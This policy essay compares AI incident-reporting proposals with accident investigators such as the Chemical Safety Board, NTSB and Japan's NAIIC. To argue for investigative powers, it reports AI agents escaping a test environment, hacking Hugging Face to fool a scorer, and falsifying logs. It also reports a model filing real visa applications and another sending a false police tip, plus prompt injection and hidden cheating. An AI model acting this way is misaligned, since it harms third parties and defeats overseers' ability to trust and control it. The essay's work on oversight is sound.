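According to Fischer and Presta, the Hugging Face report led the AI Office to open an investigation after it found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office is also looking into Anthropic, and that lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches. The EU therefore has both notification and a body that can open a case. But the AI Office enforces the Act, so its inquiry has the drawbacks of any regulator's investigation.

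### Anthropic's disclosures and the White House process

In October, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 applications for US visas. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic had told the model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead, once in May and 19 times in August. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. In July, an Anthropic model had also sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

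Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October. The next day, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, announced that companies must "immediately disclose" incidents involving their models and repair the harm (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). It called this "not optional" but named no penalty.

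No federal statute clearly backs that demand. The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of building a system through which companies would warn the government of hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its restrictions). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting discussed no new laws or rules. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027. Companies may well comply in the meantime, because the task force's leaders include the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who has other ways to put pressure on them. But the demand was made only in a press statement, and a company punished for not reporting could challenge the punishment on that ground.

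The federal system could also replace the states' systems. The California Legislature allowed the state's emergency office to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for SB 53's reporting rules if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent. The federal rules need not require any reports to California.

It is not yet settled who in Washington would read the reports. The guidelines from NIST, NSA and CISA set up channels to all three agencies. The NIST centre that helped write them is nominally independent within the Commerce Department, but its staff have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). On 12 November the task force also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes'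 *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters. Reports from victims would be a useful check on developers. For example, Hugging Face noticed the July intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

### When the clock starts

Anthropic's false police tip suggests that slow detection is a bigger problem than long reporting deadlines, although most arguments about deadlines concern their length. About two months passed before the company noticed the tip, and perhaps two weeks more before it told the police. Existing deadlines run from discovery, or from the moment a company has reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If the deadline had been 72 hours instead of 15 days, the police would have heard about a week sooner. A shorter deadline would have made no difference to a company that never looked for incidents, and such a company might even prefer not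 to look. Companies therefore need a duty to monitor for incidents as well as a duty to report them.

Short deadlines do help when a company has found something and wants to finish its own inquiry before telling anyone. Fischer and Presta report that after OpenAI learned that one of its agents had breached a portal for Australia's Medicare statistics, it waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. The chemical rule avoids this delay by requiring very little information in the first eight hours. H.R. 9477 similarly allows an incomplete initial report, which the developer supplements as it learns more.

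Incidents can also happen during outside testing, as when Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an independent laboratory was testing it. The state laws and H.R. 9477 place the duty to report on the developer, whose reporting deadline might not start to run until the laboratory tells it about the incident.

### Actual harm or near misses

A threshold based on harm is easy to apply and keeps the number of reports down, but the authorities hear about a weakness only after it has hurt someone. It was partly luck that the agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment reached Hugging Face's computers rather than a hospital's, and the failures that let them out would have been the same in either case.

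The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477, 2026) requires developers to report a near miss that was reasonably likely to pose a serious risk to the public if only "circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" prevented it. A developer need not report a near miss in which its own safeguards stopped the model. Officials therefore hear about the cases where only luck prevented harm, without having to read thousands of routine reports. But they don't hear about a case in which four safeguards failed and the fifth held, which a nuclear regulator would want to know about.

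The federal guidelines define a near miss as any event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a "control incident". A control incident is a significant action that nobody instructed an agent to take and that breaches the limits its operator set. This definition of a near miss covers the case of the fifth defence, but it could also cover many minor events. An agent that tries a locked door and gives up has arguably had a near miss, and the guidelines warn companies to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses "frequently".

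An official who receives a thousand trivial reports may miss a serious one, and a company could hide a serious incident by reporting it among a hundred minor ones. The capability clauses in H.R. 9477 create this risk of overload because they require a report whenever a model *could* materially assist serious cyberattacks or the making of certain weapons. For developers of the most advanced models, that may apply to every new release. This information is useful, but a dangerous capability is not an accident and has no cause for an investigator to find.

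Regulators also have to decide whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. The visa applications could be reported once or twenty times. One report per underlying failure, stating the number of occurrences, is more useful to an investigator because the repetition is evidence that monitoring failed.

### Testing and internal use

Most of the known escapes happened before release, so laws written for released products don't cover them. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed California's first AI safety bill, asked the state to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation and to require developers to monitor them. Its request, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise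 that party's confidential information. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* would cover incidents in training and internal use more broadly.

The differences matter, as three of this year's events show. The answers here are readings of the texts, which no court has tested.

| Event | SB 53 | OpenAI's proposed addition | H.R. 9477 | Federal guidelines (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
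| Agents take control of an internal OpenAI service | Probably not | No, because there was no third party | Probably | Yes |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | No, according to the state | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A model files real visa applications | No | No | Doubtful | Probably |

OpenAI's wording would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the takeover of OpenAI's own systems a few days earlier, when a warning might have prevented the attack. H.R. 9477 would probably have covered both. It excludes behaviour that a developer elicits solely through a test designed for the purpose, but OpenAI's test did not call for attacks on its own network or on other companies. The bill is less suited to the visa forms because it concentrates on models that evade, deceive or resist their operators, whereas the model that filed the forms seems to have done so to finish its task. The federal guidelines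 depend only on whether the agent crossed a limit, which is easier to establish than what it was trying to do.

Including tests has a drawback too, because developers run tests to provoke bad behaviour, and some would test less if they had to report every success to the government. A sensible rule would count anything an agent does outside the test environment as an incident and treat what it does inside as a test result. Engineers can check, for example, whether the agent connected to the open internet.

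### A duty to investigate, or discretion

Notification should have a lower threshold than investigation because it is much cheaper. An analyst can read a short report in an hour or two. The CSB has a budget of $14 million and opens six or seven cases a year, which is about $2 million a case. That overstates the cost of an investigation because the board also does other work, but an AI case would not be cheap either. Three people used $400,000 worth of AI models in six days on the Hugging Face inquiry. A law that required a full investigation of every reportable event would soon exhaust any likely budget, and investigators would then write shallow reports or, like the CSB, leave cases unopened.

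However, discretion over whether to investigate is valuable to a captured official, who can avoid opening a case by doing nothing. Softening a finding is riskier because the official has to overrule investigators who have seen the evidence and may object. If no case is opened, there are no witnesses and no draft report to leak, so the chance of exposure, which was the main deterrent to silence in the earlier worked example, is close to zero. NISA was able to tolerate TEPCO's delays for years in much the same way.

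A short list of compulsory cases would limit this freedom. It might include any death, and any case in which an AI agent breaks into an outside organisation's systems without instructions. The investigations would be few enough to fund, at least for now, and neither category depends on an official's view of how serious the event was. If break-ins became common, the legislature would have to raise the threshold or the budget, and doing so openly would be better than letting investigators ignore the law.

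Below the threshold for mandatory investigation, investigators should be free to choose their cases, since they may see a pattern in minor reports that the statute did not anticipate. But they should have to publish a reason whenever they decline a serious case. A page would be enough, and victims, journalists and legislators could then dispute the reasoning.

H.R. 9477 contains part of such a check. The Secretary of Commerce would have to inform ten congressional leaders of each report within 30 days, or within 48 hours if serious harm were imminent or continuing. The ten include the minority leaders of both chambers, so an official could not keep a report within one party. But the bill does not require anyone to find out why an incident happened. The investigations it authorises concern whether developers have complied with the duty to report, so the Secretary might not investigate a disaster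 that a company had reported fully and on time.

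## Powers to obtain testimony, documents and access to AI systems

Investigators need evidence, and the people who hold it may not want to give it up. A strong statute lets investigators make a company preserve evidence, enter the accident site, demand documents and objects, question people under oath, and ask a court to enforce these powers. A missed step is hard to make up for later, since no judge can make a company hand over a log it has already deleted.

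### NAIIC's borrowed power

The only legal power NAIIC held itself was to demand documents. If people refused to cooperate, it could ask a joint council of both houses of Japan's parliament to use parliament's investigative powers, which under Article 62 of the constitution include summoning witnesses and demanding records. The council would first decide whether this was necessary. NAIIC therefore could not compel a witness without the agreement of politicians, some of whose parties had run nuclear policy.

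The Diet passed the law creating NAIIC on 30 September 2011, the date Kurokawa and Ninomiya give. The National Diet of Japan's English summary says the law was passed on 30 October, but NAIIC's full Japanese report, *東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会 報告書*, gives that as the day it took effect.

NAIIC rarely needed its formal powers. It made more than 2,000 requests for documents to TEPCO, the regulators and others, and used its formal power for only 13 items. It never asked the Diet to use its own powers, because every witness NAIIC needed agreed to cooperate. Perhaps the threat of compulsion was enough, though the Cabinet's committee also won wide cooperation without that threat.

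The legal power to demand evidence mattered most when a regulator did not reply to requests. NAIIC had to use this power to get evidence that a regulator had asked the electric utilities to write its reasons for ignoring the possibility of a long loss of electricity. Neither the regulator nor the utilities had any reason to volunteer this evidence, which became some of the clearest proof of collusion.

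The regulator was probably the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), although NISA may have been involved too. The English summary names NISA, but the official Japanese report attributes the arrangement to the NSC. An archive entry for the NSC's *国会 東京電力福島原子力発電所事故調査委員会からの資料提出要求について* (2012) supports the Japanese version. The entry, filed under power supply, shows that the NSC discussed NAIIC's demand for documents on 4 June 2012. NAIIC had to report a month later, and an agency that expects an investigator to disband soon can gain a lot by answering slowly.

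NAIIC had no right of entry, and this affected the dispute over whether the earthquake had damaged reactor 1. NAIIC asked to go into the reactor building to examine the emergency cooling system. TEPCO replied that the building was dark and that radiation, debris and holes in the floor made it dangerous. In *福島第一原子力発電所１号機４階で発生した漏水の原因について* (2013), TEPCO admitted that it had been wrong about the darkness. Its staff had misjudged whether a video was filmed before or after the company put a cover over the building. TEPCO denied any intention to mislead.

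The other dangers were real, and NAIIC might not have gone in even with a right of entry. But TEPCO itself inspected the fourth floor in November 2012, four months after NAIIC reported, so a visit was possible by then. The right would at least have let NAIIC check the conditions itself or insist on sending in a camera.

A government bill, the Cabinet Secretariat's *原子力安全調査委員会設置法（案）*, would have supplied the missing power by creating a permanent commission to investigate nuclear accidents. Its investigators could have entered sites, demanded reports from the people involved and ordered them to hand over objects. NAIIC also recommended that the Diet set up a system for auditing the power companies, with a right of entry.

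### The Chemical Safety Board's powers

Congress gave the CSB nearly all of these powers directly. The board or any employee it designates can hold hearings, put witnesses under oath and issue subpoenas for testimony and evidence. It can also order any company that makes, processes, handles or stores extremely hazardous substances to answer questions in writing by a deadline.

Investigators who show their credentials and a written notice may enter any property where a qualifying accident has happened and do whatever a proper investigation requires, including inspecting records and controls and taking samples. Employees and their representatives have a right to take part in these inspections, so investigators can ask people on site other than managers about the equipment.

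The right of entry covers the scene of the accident, but the relevant records may be at a head office elsewhere. To get them, the CSB can use the Environmental Protection Agency's information-gathering powers. OpenJurist's *42 USC 7414* reproduces these powers, which extend to any premises where a company keeps the records the law requires and include a right to copy them. An AI investigator would need similar powers, because an AI incident may have no single site. In July 2026 the agents ran on OpenAI's computers, the damage was on Hugging Face's, and the people who decided to continue the test may have been in neither place.

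The CSB's statute does not expressly require anyone to preserve the scene and records until investigators arrive.

### Five subpoenas to Transocean

On 20 April 2010, gas escaped from the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a floating drilling rig owned by Transocean. Eleven people died. The CSB sent Transocean five subpoenas in 2010 and 2011, asking for written answers and records, including documents from the company's own investigation. Transocean did not fully comply because it believed the CSB had no authority to investigate the accident.

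The CSB could not fine Transocean or seize the documents, so the Justice Department had to go to court on its behalf. In March 2013 a district judge ordered Transocean to comply. The company appealed and asked to keep the documents until the appeal was over. The Fifth Circuit refused that July in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated* (2013), so Transocean had to produce them while the case continued. By then it had resisted the subpoenas for nearly three years, according to ISHN's *Transocean ordered to turn over subpoenaed documents to CSB*.

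A court will generally enforce an American agency's subpoena if the agency has authority over the subject, the information is reasonably relevant, and the demand is not unreasonably broad or burdensome. The government's initial burden of proof is "minimal", as Judge Reavley (2014), in *United States of America v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling, Incorporated*, noted when the appeal was decided. Transocean therefore concentrated on authority, and it had two arguments:

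- Congress let the CSB investigate releases from a "stationary source". The rig could move under its own power, and courts had treated it as a ship for other purposes.
- The statute barred the CSB from investigating "marine oil spills, which" the NTSB is authorised to investigate. Because of the comma, Transocean argued, the ban covered every marine oil spill.

Reavley and one colleague rejected both arguments. The rig had spent about two months over the same well, held in place by thrusters and connected to the seabed by 5,000 feet of pipe, so the drilling operation was stationary. They read "which" as "that", meaning the ban covered only spills the NTSB could investigate. The NTSB could not investigate this one because the rig was not transporting anyone or anything. In any case, the CSB was investigating the gas and the explosion, which came before the oil spill.

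The third judge, Edith Jones, thought that calling a ship a stationary source was "like holding a pig is a pony". She pointed out that a helicopter can hover over one spot, but nobody would call it stationary. Her reading of "stationary" was at least as natural as the majority's. The CSB won because the majority put more weight on the purpose of the law, and another panel might have decided differently.

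The investigation continued during the legal fight. In *Statement from Chairperson Rafael Moure-Eraso on Decision from the US Court*, Moure-Eraso (2014) noted that the CSB had published two volumes of its report that June, before the appeal ended. But they came out more than four years after the accident, and the final volumes were still to come.

A law on AI incidents will contain terms that companies can dispute, like "stationary source". A developer might argue that a model under test is not yet "deployed", or that a group of agents is not a "model". Legislators cannot foresee every such argument, and the Congress of 1990 did not foresee the one about a rig held in place by satellite positioning. But they could make delay less rewarding by requiring a company that disputes the investigator's authority to deposit the evidence with a court within days and argue afterwards. Securing evidence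 quickly matters more for AI than for drilling because models change so quickly. OpenAI launched a new flagship model within two months of the July attack, and after three years few people would still be using the one that had failed.

### Shut out of the site at West

Three years after the Transocean case, the obstacle was another part of the federal government rather than a company. On 17 April 2013 a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate and killed 15 people, according to CBS News' *ATF Accused Of Blocking Investigation Of West Explosion*.

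The CSB sent a team of 18 within 24 hours. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) also arrived, and with the state fire marshal's office it took control of the site for a criminal investigation. In a letter to Senator Barbara Boxer, the CSB (2013) said that over the following month the criminal investigators told it that it could not conduct separate interviews or write its own report, because there could be "only one version of what occurred". According to the letter, the investigators first kept CSB staff off the site, then gave them limited access on condition that they interviewed nobody.

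This lasted almost three weeks. When the CSB's first witness arrived for an interview on 7 May, four armed agents took him away for more questioning, and he reappeared about four hours later.

By the time the ATF left, the investigators had altered or removed almost all the physical evidence. They used cranes and bulldozers to look for the source of the original fire. They dug up the crater and refused to share their measurements of it, which could have helped the CSB work out the force of the explosion. They also removed ammonium nitrate that might have shown why it exploded, although a written agreement had promised the CSB its own samples. CSB staff saw company documents blowing about in the rain.

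The ATF could not determine what had started the fire, but named an electrical fault, a golf cart and an intentional act as possibilities. Firehouse's *Feds' Feud at Deadly West Plant Blast Site Exposed* reports that the authorities then returned the site to the company's lawyers, and that a CSB official said "we just don't think there's much left".

This account comes mostly from the CSB. Criminal investigators had good reason to secure the site, because many people had died there and someone might have started the fire deliberately, although the CSB knew of no evidence of arson. But Monforton (2013) quotes a newspaper report that supports the complaint about access. When a CSB director asked on 15 May for his staff to be let in, the ATF answered, "Access denied until further notice."

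The CSB's right of entry was of little use against the ATF. The board's statute requires it to coordinate with other safety agencies and makes the NTSB the lead agency for transport-related releases, but has no rule for conflicts with criminal investigators. Going to court would also have been awkward, because the ATF is part of the Justice Department, which had represented the CSB against Transocean.

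### How the NTSB's powers differ

The National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) statute, in title 49 of the US Code, closely resembles the Chemical Safety Board's on hearings, subpoenas and entry, but it also gives most NTSB investigations priority over those of other federal agencies. If the Attorney General finds signs that an intentional crime may have caused the accident, the FBI takes the lead, but the NTSB may continue its own investigation.

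After an aircraft accident, the NTSB's regulations also require the operator to preserve the wreckage and all related records, including flight recordings, until the board takes custody of them or releases them. People may disturb the wreckage to rescue the injured, to protect it from further damage or to protect the public.

| Step | NAIIC | CSB | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve | No express power | No express duty in its statute | Aircraft operators must keep wreckage and records |
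| Enter | With the operator's agreement | Any property where a qualifying accident happened | Any property where the accident happened or wreckage lies |
| Demand documents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Question under oath | Only through the Diet | Yes | Yes |
| Enforce | Ask the Diet to use its powers | Federal court | Federal court |
| If another agency wants the evidence | No express rule | Must coordinate, with no general priority | Usually has priority, except over suspected intentional crimes |

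The NTSB's rules are the best model for AI. A serious AI incident could easily attract as many investigators as West did, and several state attorneys general are already looking into the July attack. Conflicts over digital evidence should be easier to settle than the one over the crater at West, because every agency can have an identical copy of a log. The law could require whichever agency obtains digital evidence first to give the safety investigators a complete copy within, say, 48 hours. Agencies would still have to agree on who questions a witness first.

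### What an AI investigator would have to obtain

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists in detail the technical evidence investigators would need: logs of what an agent received and did, documents about the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Investigators would also need records that show what people knew and decided.

| Evidence | A question it could answer |
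|---|---|
| Transcripts, including the model's raw reasoning | Did the agent misunderstand its instructions, or understand and disregard them? |
| The exact model version, earlier versions and a log of changes | Did a particular update introduce the fault? |
| Prompts, test instructions and settings | Did the developer's own wording or design encourage the behaviour? |
| Logs from the software around the model and from its tools | Did a filter fail, or did the agent never receive an error message? |
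| Access records | Which systems did the agent reach, and which employees opened the alert? |
| Internal messages and approvals | Who knew about the problem, and why did work continue? |
| The means to rerun the episode | How often does this happen, and what prevents it? |

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows why access to a model's raw reasoning matters. In 2025 researchers found that an attacker could make the assistant reveal confidential data by sending a user an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether the model had mistaken the attacker's instructions for the user's, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The reasoning transcripts might have shown which fault occurred, and therefore whether the remedy was a better way of marking who wrote what or different training.

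A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer, so investigators can't rely on it alone. In research that Ezell and colleagues cite, penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. Investigators therefore also need to know whether the developer trained the model this way, and to compare the reasoning with what the agent did.

The model version matters because even a developer may not know which change caused a problem. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model and found that it had become excessively flattering. The company suspected several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. An investigator would need the intermediate versions to test these changes one at a time, and could do little more than guess without them. The instructions around a model can matter just as much. In May 2025 someone altered the standing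 instructions of Grok, xAI's chatbot, and it began raising alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

Access records and internal messages could show whether the people who restarted OpenAI's hacking tests in July knew about the agents' message board. Investigators could then take testimony under oath to learn what the messages leave out, such as a conversation in a corridor or a belief that somebody else was dealing with it.

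Investigators also need to know that they have received everything. METR and Redwood could only request data, and they noticed for themselves that some was missing. A statutory investigator should be able to search the company's systems directly, with a company engineer to explain how they work. A senior officer should also have to certify under oath that the company has handed over everything requested. A false certificate would be an offence in itself, which would give the officer a personal reason to check.

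### Why a rerun may not repeat the event

Running the same model with the same instructions may not reproduce what an AI agent did, whereas an engineer who suspects a valve can test an identical one. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and developers usually have it choose partly at random. Investigators can repeat the random choices if someone recorded the settings, including the starting number for the random generator (the seed). Small differences can remain even then, because computer chips round their calculations, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests they are processing at the time. These differences can change a word, which can alter everything that follows.

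The effect grows with the length of the task. Suppose that a rerun has a 99.9% chance of matching the original at each step. The chance of matching it for all of *n* steps is:

0.999ⁿ

The chance that an agent run repeats exactly is about 37% for 1,000 steps and about one in 22,000 for 10,000 steps. A long run is therefore unlikely to repeat exactly, even under good conditions.

The model's surroundings also change between the incident and a rerun. A website may have new content, and the victim of an attack will have repaired the weakness. In July about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, so each agent's behaviour depended on when the others wrote. The model may also respond differently if it detects signs that the rerun is a test.

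Reruns are still useful if investigators treat them as experiments rather than re-enactments. They can restore an agent's transcript to the point just before a critical decision, let the model continue from there a few hundred times, and count how often it makes the same choice. Then they can change one detail and count again. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the July agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool an automated scorer. An investigator could test this by telling the model that no scorer exists and checking whether it attacks less often.

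Failing to reproduce an event proves little unless the number of attempts is large. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, there is a 37% chance that 100 reruns will show no misbehaviour. About 300 reruns are needed to reduce that chance to 5%. A developer that reports being unable to reproduce an event should therefore have to say how many times it tried and under what conditions.

All of this requires the original model in working order, along with its prompts, its surrounding software and the recorded responses of its tools. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access for investigators, at the developers' premises or through a restricted connection with technical support. If a developer has shut the model down as a precaution, as OpenAI did after the July attack, a statute could let investigators order the developer to run it for them in a sealed environment. Investigators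 would have to take the risk of another escape seriously, because they would be trying to provoke the behaviour that caused the first one.

### Protecting records from the agents

A legal duty to keep logs is not enough if the system under investigation can falsify them, as some of the July agents did. Developers can reduce this danger by immediately sending each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. The agents should have no credentials for that machine.

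Developers can also make later changes to their logs detectable. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint, called a hash, from any file, and changing a single character produces a different fingerprint. If each log entry includes the fingerprint of the one before, anyone who alters an old entry must also recalculate every later fingerprint. If the developer sends the latest fingerprint to the investigation board every hour, the recalculated fingerprints will not match the board's copies. This reveals tampering by the company's employees as well as by its agents, and it discloses no company secrets because the fingerprints reveal nothing about the logs' contents.

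But a fingerprint can show only that nobody has changed an entry since the system recorded it. A perfectly protected log would still have preserved the July agents' false outputs. To catch these, investigators need a second record from equipment the agent did not control, such as network hardware or the computers it contacted. Hugging Face's logs were valuable partly for this reason. The duty to preserve evidence should therefore extend to victims and to suppliers such as cloud companies, with compensation if the work is expensive.

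### How long to keep the evidence

A preservation duty must require developers to keep all logs for a minimum period, because a company may not discover an incident for months. Once anyone suspects a problem, developers should keep everything relevant until the investigators allow them to delete it.

Ezell and colleagues propose keeping complete logs for an initial period, and for longer when agents are put to riskier uses such as handling money. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Thirty days would have been too short for two of this year's incidents. OpenAI's agents made their first known attempt to get around its controls on 8 May, 73 days before the company realised that they had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic took about four months to discover the first false visa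 application. Requiring logs to be kept for at least one year for any agent that can act on other computer systems would cover both cases with some margin.

Storage would not be a serious obstacle. If each of the 1,300 transcripts in the July inquiry contained five million tokens, or roughly 20 megabytes of text, together they would take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. Images, video and complete copies of computer systems need much more space, so developers might keep those only for incidents and high-risk tests.

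Records of decisions should be kept longer than logs. The NSC dismissed the risk of a long power loss in 1993, and 19 years later NAIIC was still looking for evidence of how it had reached that view. If an AI company decides that a safeguard is unnecessary, it should write down its reasons and keep them for at least as long as anyone uses the model, and for some years afterwards. Investigators could not have subpoenaed records of NISA's tsunami evaluations, because NISA kept none.

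A company's duty to stop deleting records should begin as soon as someone there has reason to suspect an incident, without waiting for a letter from an official. The state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve evidence on 4 August, but OpenAI had already replaced the compromised internal service on 6 July. A company under attack has to repair its systems, but it can usually copy them first, and the law should require this unless the delay would put people in danger.

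### Lawful reasons to withhold evidence

Companies will have some legitimate grounds for refusing a demand. One is legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice. A company might have its lawyers run the whole internal inquiry and then claim that everything in it is privileged. But in *Upjohn* (1981), the US Supreme Court held that the privilege covers what people tell the lawyers, not the underlying facts, so investigators can still ask an engineer what happened. An AI law could also require a technical account of each incident, separate from any legal advice. If the two sides disagree about whether a document is privileged, a judge can read it in private and decide.

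The Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. It doesn't let companies withhold incriminating records, including an AI agent's transcripts, but individual employees can still refuse to testify. Federal law allows many agencies, with the Attorney General's approval, to compel testimony in return for a promise that prosecutors will not use it against the witness. Congress could give an investigator of AI incidents the same power. The investigator should use it sparingly and only after consulting prosecutors, because compelled testimony can make a later trial harder.

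Trade secrets can justify limiting publication, but they are a poor reason to keep evidence from investigators. Under the CSB's statute, the board gets the documents, and a company that wants them kept confidential has to convince the board that publication would probably do substantial harm to its competitive position. This exception doesn't cover data about what companies released into the air or allow the board to withhold anything from Congress. A similar rule for AI could let companies keep their training methods secret, but never what an agent did to somebody else's systems. In August, OpenAI decided how many excerpts from the agents' reasoning the public could read, a decision that investigators would have made under the CSB's rule.

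Investigators should also avoid collecting secrets they don't need. A copy of a frontier model in a government office would be an attractive target for thieves, and investigators could run most tests on the developer's own secure machines.

The transcripts of customers' agents may contain medical questions, passwords or private letters. Ezell and colleagues suggest publishing redacted versions and letting investigators see more complete ones, with codes in place of users' names. Privacy laws generally allow a company to keep data when another law requires it, so a clear statutory duty to keep transcripts would also protect developers from complaints that they had kept too much. The hardest cases involve business customers who have paid for the developer to store nothing. Those customers could keep their own encrypted logs of any agent that acts on outside systems, and hand over the key only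 if there is an incident. The tests that went wrong in July raise fewer privacy problems because no customers took part.

If an incident involves military or intelligence work, an investigator without a security clearance will not be able to see much of the evidence. Clearances can take months, so a board should have some cleared staff before it needs them. Those staff could put classified findings in an annex for the relevant committees of Congress and publish the rest. If an agency withholds evidence even from cleared investigators, the agency's head should have to put the refusal in writing, and the public report should state that the evidence is incomplete.

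Evidence held abroad is the hardest to compel. American courts can order a company within their reach to produce documents it controls on foreign servers, but they have little power over a developer with no American business. In aviation, under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built it may send representatives. AI has no such treaty. Until one exists, a country could make access to its market conditional on keeping evidence available to its investigators, and friendly countries could agree to preserve logs at one another's request.

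Such a condition would not help with models that anyone can download. Their developers may have no logs of how people use them and may not know who has copies. The only transcripts are then on the computers of whoever ran the agent, so a preservation duty that applied only to developers would miss them. Businesses that run agents on other people's systems would also need to keep records, although criminals who do this will not comply.

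## Protecting the investigator's independence

Investigators with strong legal powers still depend on other people for their jobs, money and staff. A government that dislikes an investigation can leave seats on the investigating board empty, cut the board's budget or dismiss its members, and a company can hire away the board's best engineers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has often been short of members, and in 2026 the White House proposed closing it for the sixth time.

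### Empty seats

The president nominates members to the CSB's five seats, the Senate confirms them, and each serves a fixed five-year term. Members must have technical qualifications, professional standing and knowledge of fields such as accident reconstruction, according to the CSB's *Board Members*. They approve investigation reports and major budget decisions, so a shortage of members can hold up the staff's work.

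The board has had such shortages for years. Katherine Lemos was its only member from May 2020 to February 2022, according to AIHA's *Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Gains Two New Members* (2022). Two members then joined her, but she left that summer. A third member arrived in February 2023 and left in July 2025. Since then the board has had two members, Sylvia Johnson and its chair, Steve Owens.

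The EPA Office of Inspector General's *The CSB's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (2026) explains that either member of a two-member board can block a report, because a tie results in no action, and that a single member could approve the budget but not an investigation report or a safety recommendation. Safety+Health's *Inspector general says vacant seats may hinder Chemical Safety Board’s effectiveness* notes that both remaining members' terms end in February 2027. The CSB's statute does not let members stay on after their terms end, so unless the Senate confirms someone soon, nobody will be able to approve the board's reports.

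A president doesn't have to explain leaving a board seat empty, so it is hard to tell hostility from neglect. A statement in the record of a 2022 U.S. Senate hearing called the condition of the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) "purposely created". But President Biden, who did not try to close the CSB, also never filled more than three of its seats.

By mid-2022 the CSB had 17 overdue investigations, which it did not finish until the end of 2023. One concerned a fire at a chemical storage terminal in Deer Park, Texas, in March 2019. The board published its report in July 2023, so other terminals with the same weaknesses waited more than four years for its advice. The vacancies were only partly to blame, because many investigators had also left.

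Congress gave the NTSB better protection against this problem. Its members may stay until a successor arrives, and no more than three of the five may belong to one party. A law for AI could copy both rules. But letting members stay on also lets a president who likes the current members keep them for years without asking the Senate to confirm them again.

The qualifications also affect what a board notices. Marie Gluesenkamp Perez, who represents Longview in Congress, wants the CSB to include people who have worked in mills, because "mill conditions are not lab conditions". An AI board made up only of researchers might similarly overlook how a tired on-call engineer responds to the fortieth alert of the night.

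### Damage from inside

Some of the CSB's worst troubles came from inside the agency, not from the White House or the industry. Its members fought over the chair's powers within two years of its opening. In 2013 the EPA's inspector general, who also oversees the CSB, told Congress that the board was withholding documents sought for an inquiry into whether CSB officials had improperly learned the names of whistleblowers. A House committee's staff reported in 2014 that poor management and a hostile workplace had driven experienced investigators away. The chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, resigned in 2015, after the inspector general found that he and other officials had used private email for official business.

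These failures gave the board's opponents an argument for closing it. They also show that investigators need oversight and that it is difficult to choose who should provide it. The EPA's inspector general, who oversees the CSB, is independent of the EPA's leaders but works inside an agency whose rules the CSB criticises. Congress keeps this arrangement because a separate inspector general would be expensive for such a small board. An AI board could instead share an inspector general with an agency that has no part in AI policy.

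The investigator's overseer should be able to examine spending, delays and the treatment of staff, but not to change a finding about an accident. The boundary is sometimes unclear. A complaint that an investigation is taking too long may be fair, or it may come from someone who wants to stop it.

### Six proposals to close the board

President Trump has asked Congress to end the CSB's funding in every budget he has proposed. Congress refused the first five times, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding*. For fiscal 2026, the House first proposed $8.2 million and the Senate $14.4 million. They settled on $14 million, $400,000 less than the year before, according to King & Spalding's *Chemical Safety Board Retains Funding in FY 2026 Budget* (2026).

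A proposal to close an agency can harm it even if the proposal fails. In 2025, before Congress had voted, the CSB published a document saying it expected to begin closing before the new fiscal year (AIHA, *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year*, 2025). Investigators who read it had good reason to look for other jobs.

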